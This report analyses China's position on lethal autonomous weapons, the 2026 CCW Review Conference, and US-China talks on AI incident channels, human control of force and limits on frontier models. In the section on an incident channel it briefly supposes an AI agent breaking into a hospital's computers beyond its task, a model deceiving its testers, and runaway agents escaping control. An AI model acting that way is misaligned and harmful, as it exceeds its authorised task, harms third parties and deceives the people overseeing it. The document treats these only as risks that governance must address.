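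Bessent's version covers far more decisions than the 2024 promise but requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Using a nuclear weapon is clearly a major military decision, so Trump and Xi have probably kept the substance of the earlier promise. But Bessent's summary in a television interview is weaker evidence of a commitment than a sentence both governments have published, and they don't appear to have publicly repeated the 2024 wording.

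## China's position in the talks on autonomous weapons

In April 2018 China told other governments it wanted a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its diplomats have supported some kind of treaty ever since, and Fortune (2021) listed China with Austria and New Zealand among the countries favouring a ban. But China defines fully autonomous weapons so narrowly that an army could comply with its ban without giving up any weapon it wants.

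Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that limits particular arms, such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Diplomats there call autonomous weapons "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### Five features of an "unacceptable" weapon

Also in 2018, China gave the CCW's expert group a paper listing five basic features of LAWS. It repeated the list almost unchanged in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), but for a different purpose. The five features now described only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which countries should prohibit. China added a separate class of "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. An unacceptable weapon has these features:

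- **Lethality:** it carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** people neither intervene nor have control "during the entire process of executing a task".
- **Impossibility for termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

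China suggested that countries consider a legal ban on weapons with "all of the five characteristics", modeled on the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol forbids countries from using or transferring these lasers but doesn't expressly forbid building them.

China wrote that the features of unacceptable weapons include these five but are "not limited to" them. That could mean that other features might also make a weapon unacceptable, or that a weapon must have more than these five to be unacceptable. China also never wrote that a weapon with four of the features is permissible, only that one with all five clearly isn't. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, reads the list as cumulative, so that the ban applies only to a weapon with every feature. He reports that China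 kept this threshold through the expert group's sessions in 2025. This is the most natural reading, and China has not corrected it in four years.

Under China's position, acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must "always" be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must also comply with the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Nobody has to approve each attack, and as Mako points out, this is closer to having a human on the loop than in it. Like PLA Daily's rule that the commander decides, the position does not rule out a machine picking its own targets.

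### Three weapons the ban would miss

Three invented weapons show how little the ban would cover.

A *loitering munition* circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it. This model has no radio link, so nobody can call it back. A *drone swarm* searches for armoured vehicles and selects which ones to attack by itself, but an officer can send an abort command. A *self-learning robot gun* changes its tactics after every battle in ways its designers didn't foresee, and it has no off switch. Its software is designed to shoot only at soldiers.

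| | Loitering munition | Drone swarm | Self-learning gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes | Arguably not | Yes |
| Nobody can stop it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | Yes |
| **Has all five features?** | No | No | No |
| **Meets the test for "acceptable"?** | No | Probably | No |

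Even the self-learning gun falls outside the ban, which covers only weapons that kill regardless of whom they find. The gun has a target list, though it might be terrible at telling soldiers from farmers. A designer could therefore avoid the ban by adding some target recognition, however poor. If the gun did fire at everyone, using it would already be illegal, because the laws of war prohibit indiscriminate attacks.

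An ordinary buried landmine comes as close to the definition as the self-learning gun does, lacking only the ability to learn. It kills with nobody present, its owner can't call it off, and it can kill a child as easily as a soldier. Chinese survey respondents agreed on average that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, so they might expect a ban to cover more than this definition does.

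The loitering munition and the self-learning gun also fail the test for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend them. They therefore belong to neither of China's two classes. Mako does not address this gap and treats any weapon without all five features as allowed if people are suitably involved. Taken literally, the test for acceptable weapons would also rule out many missiles that armies already own, since nobody can recall them after launch. But China wants each country to decide on its own measures for acceptable weapons, so no other government could hold the PLA to the literal reading.

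Radio jamming, one reason Chinese military writers want more autonomous drones, would block the swarm's abort command. China's paper doesn't settle whether a weapon that people can stop only when the radio link works counts as one they can stop "at any time".

### Why China wants a narrow ban

China argued in 2022 that automating some steps in an attack doesn't necessarily make a weapon indiscriminate, so a general ban could deprive countries of legitimate means of defence and interfere with peaceful uses of the same technology. It said that autonomy in reconnaissance drones, for example, does no humanitarian harm because it plays no part in killing. It also wanted the experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from weapons aimed at people.

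China was open about the military advantages of autonomy, which makes a weapon less dependent on people and outside support, more adaptable and more likely to survive. China also thought military AI should reduce casualties among soldiers, protect civilians and prevent unintended escalation, although many Chinese scholars expect it to make escalation harder to control.

Its other, practical argument was that the more technologies the talks cover, the more governments disagree and the harder it becomes to agree on anything. This has some merit, since the blinding laser protocol dealt with one narrow and repellent kind of weapon. But that ban required giving up a weapon that already existed, as a Chinese company was marketing a blinding laser in 1995, the year of the protocol.

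The five-feature ban wouldn't require anyone to give up a comparable product, because a general has no use for a weapon that attacks everyone, may turn on friendly troops and can't be switched off. Mako calls China's position comfortable because the ban leaves out a wide range of autonomous weapons, many of which China is developing. These weapons could still break the laws of war by misidentifying civilians, and it would be hard to say which commander was responsible. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review new weapons, but China reveals very little about its reviews. Mako adds that other major powers aren't much more open.

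A European proposal from the same period shows that a two-tier ban needn't be this narrow. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, France, Germany and five other European countries wanted to outlaw lethal weapons completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate the rest. That rule might well ban the self-learning gun, because it wouldn't matter whether the gun had a target list. The expert group discussed the two-tier approach in 2022 but couldn't reach enough agreement, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

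The critics are right about what China's proposed ban would do. China's motive is less certain, because a government could sincerely see a narrow ban as a first step. China did invite more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but its later papers and statements have not proposed banning any wider category.

### What China signed and how it voted

Outside the CCW, China abstained in 2023 on the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It abstained again on 6 November 2025, when the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a resolution urging the CCW to finish its work on the elements of a possible agreement. Mako reports that 156 countries voted for the 2025 resolution, while the United States and Russia voted against it.

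A month before that vote, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN that it supported negotiating a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature". By abstaining, China neither sided against 156 countries nor agreed that the conditions were mature.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are voluntary, take place outside the UN, and produce only non-binding texts. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a call to action. China's ambassador, Tan Jian, urged countries to work through the UN and to oppose the pursuit of absolute military advantage, according to Gizmodo's *China calls for more international cooperation*.

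China didn't endorse the next two summit texts. Nearly 100 countries attended the Seoul summit in September 2024, and nearly 60 endorsed its "blueprint for action", according to Computing's *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*. Fortune ran a similar headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months after the summit, Xi agreed with Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China probably wasn't trying to keep the option of letting AI launch nuclear missiles, as the two headlines might suggest. The blueprint was broader than that agreement, since it covered military AI in general and called for human involvement in all decisions related to nuclear weapons, not only the decision to use them.

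In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to consider a 20-point declaration. It called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Only 35 countries signed it, BTW Media reported. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists China, the United States, Israel and Russia among those that refused. China's defence ministry made its promise of human control over weapons, which Xinhua carried in English, just five weeks later.

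The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which every country would be safer if all showed restraint but each fears being the only one that does. That would explain why a country refuses to give up a weapon better than why it refuses to sign a declaration that nobody can enforce. Countries may care as much about who writes the rules as about what is in them. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* argues that Washington dislikes writing rules with countries such as China and would rather set them with its allies. China may have a similar objection to summits that it doesn't organise, since its diplomats regularly say that the rules should come from the UN.

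### Waiting for conditions to mature

China has consistently preferred the CCW as the forum for these talks. At the previous CCW Review Conference, in December 2021, Chinese ambassador Li Song said that rules were needed and that great powers in particular should show restraint in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. Governments there couldn't agree to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed major military powers. In October 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again told the UN that the CCW was the most appropriate forum and that weapons should stay under human control.

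China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, contains little new, and much of it is about China's help with clearing landmines. In the one paragraph on military AI, China repeats that the CCW is the right forum and hopes for "substantive progress as soon as possible", but it doesn't mention the five features. China also asked for consensus and for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns. Requiring consensus would let China keep its veto, although treaty supporters can reply that a treaty without the major powers would leave the most powerful armies unrestrained.

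According to Mako, China's "mature" conditions include prior agreement on what autonomous weapons are and what a treaty would cover. By that standard, conditions improved a good deal in September 2026, when the expert group adopted a report by consensus after 30 days of formal meetings. The group had worked since 2024 on a set of elements for an agreement, and SIPRI explains that its mandate left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The report includes a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems, a requirement for human judgment and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. The American delegate said that agreement on how to describe these weapons had "long eluded us".

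Reaching agreement meant dropping material that some states wanted. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on applying human control in practice, and of any ethical considerations. Italy noted that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". That wording sounds flexible enough to suit China's test for acceptable weapons.

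The following week, the parties met to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), an automatic transcript of the opening debate, records China as favouring "new rules to regulate new and emerging technologies" and hoping that the parties would find a plan for the next stage that they could all accept. In a shorter statement the next day, recorded in a United Nations transcript with the same title, China welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the CCW, and expected "consensus-based negotiations" to produce "a mutually acceptable mandate".

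China was talking there about negotiating the *mandate*, meaning the instructions for the next round of talks, not a treaty. It didn't say what the mandate should contain, but other delegations did. Austria, South Africa, New Zealand and Sri Lanka asked for a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a place for discussion. The United States wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies, with more meetings and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

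China could fairly say that the experts had not settled everything a treaty would cover. But one of its main conditions for negotiations had largely been met, and it still did not say that it was time to negotiate.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026 with a dispute over procedure, and Russia blocked the agenda that day. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak.

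Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed launching negotiations, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the talks, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

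*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which mark text that delegations disagree on. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed to understand. Treaty supporters then made several concessions to win over Russia and the United States. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was removed too.

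Under the draft at about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the parties would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected, and the head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no permission to agree to any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The parties accepted this version, with 2028 as the target date. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explained that the resulting rules could be binding or optional.

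Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could look disappointing. Campaigners criticized it harshly. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, concludes that countries serious about the problem will have to address it elsewhere.

The verb may matter less than the reaction to it suggested. In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's urging, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a treaty in 2024. But unlike that committee, the CCW's parties have no instruction to write a convention, so Russia or the United States can spend two years discussing the text and then refuse to make it binding.

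The public accounts don't record what China said that week. Neither Løvold nor the Associated Press mentions China, and much of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. China did accept the outcome, which any party could have blocked. It was the sort of mutually acceptable mandate China had asked for in September. Løvold had good reason to report any Chinese obstruction, so the omission suggests that China wasn't among the leading objectors. It doesn't show that China supported "negotiate" at two in the morning, because a government content with delay had no need to speak while Russia was objecting.

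### Where the three sides stand

| | China | United States | Treaty supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New binding rules | Yes, when conditions are "mature" | Wants to clarify existing law first | Yes, a protocol by 2028 or sooner |
| What to ban | Weapons with all five features | Proposed no new bans in September 2026 | Weapons outside human control; for some countries, also those that target people |
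| Human role | People can suspend the weapon at any time | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Enough control for the circumstances of each use |
| UN vote, November 2025 | Abstained | Against | For |

China is closer in principle to the treaty supporters than to Washington, because it accepts that some autonomous weapons need a legal ban of their own. But the ban it supports would leave the PLA almost as free to build and use such weapons as American policy leaves the Pentagon. The talks due to end in 2028 will test China's position more directly if treaty supporters propose banning weapons that meet only two or three of China's five conditions, such as any lethal machine that nobody can stop.

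## Which international agreements these views would support or block

By December 2026, China and the United States had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the American side, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Neither promise requires a country to give up a weapon or delay a model, and most of the Chinese views on AI danger are compatible with promises of this kind. Far fewer would support a broad ban on autonomous weapons or a limit on the most capable models.

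### How opinion reaches Chinese policy

Chinese citizens can't vote a leader out over a treaty, but officials do track public opinion. State media companies sell reports on online opinion to government offices, and Xinhua's journalists write internal bulletins for officials. In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent requests for help with welfare payments to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third replied, and counties were considerably more responsive when the writer hinted at collective action or a complaint to higher officials.

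Leaders have more control over which opinions count in foreign policy. Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that Beijing allows nationalist protests when it wants to show foreigners its resolve, and stops them when it wants room to compromise. It allowed them in 1999, after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and held them back in 2001, after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided. Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested public reactions in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Chinese respondents disapproved when their government threatened force and then did nothing, but less so if it justified its restraint by promising future success. A leader who wanted an AI agreement could therefore probably win public support for it.

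Public pressure seems to have affected AI policy on everyday matters, but there has been no similar case involving weapons. The State Council urged caution about automation after months of anxiety over jobs, and the Ministry of Education promised to regulate AI in schools after an outcry on Weibo.

The PLA has a more direct route to Xi, through the Central Military Commission, than China's diplomats, whose ministry has no authority over the armed forces. Officers can tell Xi what the military would lose under a ban, and few people outside the military know enough to contradict them. Their complaints about unreliable AI could help an agreement on human control, but their wish to find and strike targets faster would count against a strict one.

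Scientists need an invitation to advise China's leaders. Gao Wen, who wrote about catastrophic risk before officials did, lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Such access is valuable, but leaders choose their lecturers, so it is hard to know whether an expert changed their minds or told them what they already believed. Xi's own judgment matters most. No Chinese legislature or newspaper would stop him from making an agreement, or hold him to it if he later changed his mind.

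Voters in a democracy have more influence, but it is limited. *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies* (2020), by Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo, found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force in a hypothetical crisis when told that the public favoured it. But most Americans in the 2023 polls wanted a six-month pause on large AI systems, and the US government didn't order one. The American system is better at stopping agreements, since a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate and 34 senators can block it. The Chinese students who thought safe AI required cooperation with the United States had no comparable way to block or force through a policy.

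### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks when they met in Beijing two years later, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In Manhattan on 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

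Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House that week. People's Daily's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. It also reports that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

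On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks.

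The two governments have described the same talks differently.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | AI Dialogue | Super Intelligence Dialogue |
| Human control | AI should always remain under human control | No major military operation without a human involved |
| Global rules | Wants international cooperation on AI governance | Opposes global regulation |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Chinese state media still report Xi as talking about AI. More importantly, Xinhua left out the military understanding, which Bessent called one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to AsiaOne. Xi's sentence about human control could cover weapons, chatbots or both.

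The U.S. and Chinese governments openly disagree on global AI rules. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed them, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, had already warned that the U.S.-China dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

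### A channel for AI incidents

Suppose an AI agent belonging to a company in Shanghai breaks into an American hospital's computers while trying to finish an unrelated task. American analysts trace the attack to China and suspect the PLA. If the two governments had a working channel, a Chinese official could say within the hour that it was an accident, explain how to recognise the agent's traffic and report when engineers had shut the agent down.

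Many Chinese views support such a channel. TC260 wants monitoring and early warning, Xi has called for emergency response systems, and the scholars who study escalation fear this kind of misunderstanding. The two countries also take part as equals, and China gives up no capability by joining.

Secrecy is the main obstacle. Beijing has cut off military channels or left calls unanswered in past crises, and officials who hide bad news from their superiors are unlikely to volunteer it to Washington. A report could also expose a weakness. The former American officials whom Chow interviewed supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and China's Ministry of State Security could cite that as a reason to say as little as possible.

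The two governments have also left the hardest details open. As Berkowitz wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it isn't clear which incidents are serious enough for the channel or what each country would tell the other. In mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The original American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, so a laboratory that caught its model deceiving testers might not have to report it, even though such cases could give the earliest warning of a loss of control.

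When a country reports no incidents, nobody can verify whether it had none or hid them. But each side can compare the reports it receives with the incidents it detects itself. If American analysts detected five intrusions by runaway Chinese AI agents and Beijing had reported four, they could start to trust the reporting channel, but they would know it was useless if Beijing had reported none.

Washington would have to accept some embarrassment, since most of the known incidents have involved American models. It would also need American companies to tell the government quickly when something went wrong. Another difficulty is that trade officials have done much of the work. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). These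 officials can deal with a company's chatbot but have no authority over drones, so the planned military memorandum would have to cover those.

### Rules on human control of force

China and the United States already use similar language about human control. PLA Daily calls for commanders to make the final decision, and Bessent says no major operation should start without a human. Robin Geiss, director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, said at Tsinghua University in mid-2026 that countries broadly agreed on keeping human control over force and keeping AI out of nuclear command. He thought a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now and wanted China and the United States to talk to each other, as Yang reported in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (2026).

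Experts from the two countries have tried to make the shared language more concrete. In Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September, an American and a Chinese author set out steps their countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. The following month, experts at Brookings discussed how to make the official dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial work like this can give negotiators a text to start from, but neither government has to adopt it.

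A numerical rule would show how strong the agreement is. For example, it might require an officer to spend at least 60 seconds on the evidence for each target. If software proposes 200 targets an hour, one officer has only 18 seconds for each, so the army would need four officers or would have to attack more slowly. PLA writers who worry about automation bias should welcome the rule. Those who want the fastest possible kill chain would probably object, as would many American officers.

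Judging by the nine-country survey, Chinese public opinion would not be an obstacle to an agreement, but the question of who drafts it might be. China endorsed the call to action at the 2023 summit in The Hague but never joined the American declaration on military AI announced there, as Araya and He note in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI* (2024). The two texts had much in common, but the United States wrote the declaration and asked others to sign. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at Geiss's lecture that China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe. His view is more favourable to a two-country deal than the usual Chinese position that rules should come from the UN, though he no longer speaks for the PLA.

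The two armies could verify a 60-second rule by keeping records of who approved which attack and when, and showing them to each other after a disputed incident. But the records would reveal targets and tactics, and they couldn't prove that an officer had spent the minute considering the attack. More modestly, each army could publish the rules it uses to review its weapons. This would be a bigger concession for China, because the Pentagon's directive is already public. The United States would still have to replace its flexible standard of "appropriate levels" of judgment with one that another country could check.

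### A ban on some autonomous weapons

China supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons in principle, but defines them so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want. The survey suggests that a wider ban might be acceptable if it allowed some defensive systems. Chinese respondents tended to call lethal autonomous weapons morally unacceptable, but they approved of an autonomous system that defends a battlefield. A ban on machines that hunt people and can't be called off, with an exception for systems that shoot down missiles, would fit both answers.

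An agreement limiting autonomous weapons would conflict with some of the PLA's interests, because some Chinese military writers want more autonomy for drones and underwater vehicles that lose contact with their operators. Scholars who fear accidental escalation worry about giving weapons that autonomy, but officers planning for a war have more direct access to the Central Military Commission.

Araya and He point to the Cold War as a precedent, when Washington and Moscow agreed to limit several kinds of weapons, including intermediate-range missiles. The comparison suggests that rivals can reach such agreements, but limits on AI weapons would be harder to verify. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a line of software that makes one of them wait for permission, and an army could change that line overnight.

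Some features are easier to inspect, such as a radio receiver for an abort command. If a treaty required every drone to carry one, inspectors could check a random sample. They would catch an army that had built thousands of drones without receivers, but they couldn't prove that the drones with receivers would abort when commanded. The United States would first have to accept a new legal ban, which it has so far opposed, and then let foreign inspectors near its weapons.

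Geiss instead suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define. He named no thresholds, but one might be a swarm's ability to pick its own human targets. Chinese strategists who fear that American sensors will expose China's nuclear missiles would probably support a moratorium if it covered those sensors. But many Chinese writers also believe that the United States is ahead, and they might oppose a moratorium because it would preserve that lead.

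### Limits on the most capable models

An agreement could bar companies from training models above a certain level of capability until they could show that people would stay in control. Several eminent Chinese scientists have asked for such limits, and the *Qiushi* article of November 2026 warned of an intelligence explosion that could threaten human survival. If Kyle Chan is right that Beijing cares more about putting AI into factories than about AGI, a limit on the most powerful models might also be less of a sacrifice for China than it seems.

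Most of the other evidence suggests that these views would not support an agreement to pause or limit AI development. Students in Beijing and respondents to the Center for Long-Term AI's survey wanted regulation but not a pause. TC260 still puts development first. Chinese critics suspect that American talk of slowing down is meant to hold China back, and a limit set at the level of today's best American models would not reduce that suspicion if export controls kept China from reaching that level.

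China's own plans for global AI governance don't include such a limit. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control, giving developing countries a larger voice and ending exclusive blocs that obstruct other countries' AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The government also issued an action plan that combined shared infrastructure and open-source technology with work on safety. Much of this would speed up the spread of AI. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, again called for countries to cooperate on governance in November 2026.

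Neither China nor the United States signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month, even though it sets no common risk limits. According to The Next Web, six countries and ten companies promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Beijing and Washington had agreed to an incident channel between them only weeks earlier, so sharing alerts was probably not their only objection. The choice of forum may also have mattered, as it seems to have with the summits on military AI.

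Verifying a limit on AI training would be intrusive but might be possible, because training a leading model takes many chips running for a long time. If the limit were 10²⁶ calculations and each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach it, and one with 100,000 chips would need about 29. Inspectors who knew how many chips a country had, and how much electricity they used, could therefore estimate whether anyone there could break the limit. The estimate would become less reliable as better methods produced the same capability from fewer calculations, and a company could also split its training between undeclared sites.

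Counting chips would also be awkward for China in particular, because an honest declaration would show Washington how many chips China had made, bought or smuggled, and so where the export controls were failing. Beijing would want something in return, most likely looser controls.

The Trump administration shows little sign of offering that, which would require an American president to accept inspectors in American data centres and tell the companies that are ahead to stop. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in other countries. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne. Trump gave the same reason in September for his reluctance to add guardrails. The official dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, according to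 ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

### Shared fear against distrust

Optimists think the fear of losing control of AI could lead China and the United States to cooperate even if they don't trust each other, because an AI that escaped from a laboratory in California would threaten Beijing too. The optimists' best evidence is that Xi raised human control with Trump in person, and that the two governments agreed on an incident channel while competing fiercely over chips. Pessimists can reply that the channel required little of either government, and that Chinese officials may mean control by the Party when they talk about human control.

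The pessimists have plenty of evidence of distrust. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counts technology competition among the questions the September meeting left unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip curbs could test the détente. Secrecy adds to the distrust, because the PLA publishes so little that American planners will tend to assume the worst about its weapons.

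Optimists answer that rivals make arms agreements because they distrust each other, and use inspections to make up for the lack of trust. The Soviet Union was at least as secretive as China, yet in 1987 it agreed to let American inspectors into its missile bases. This answers the concern about secrecy better than the concern about military advantage. By 1987 both countries had thousands of nuclear weapons and knew roughly how much advantage another missile would bring. Nobody knows how much advantage a lead in AI would bring, and as long as PLA writers and American officials both think it could decide a war, neither military will want to stop first.

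That makes the incident channel the most likely of the four agreements to work, followed by a joint statement on human control that leaves the details vague. A serious accident could change this order by making the drawbacks of a limit on models seem small. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, where they could define an "incident" or publish matching Chinese and English texts of the military understanding.
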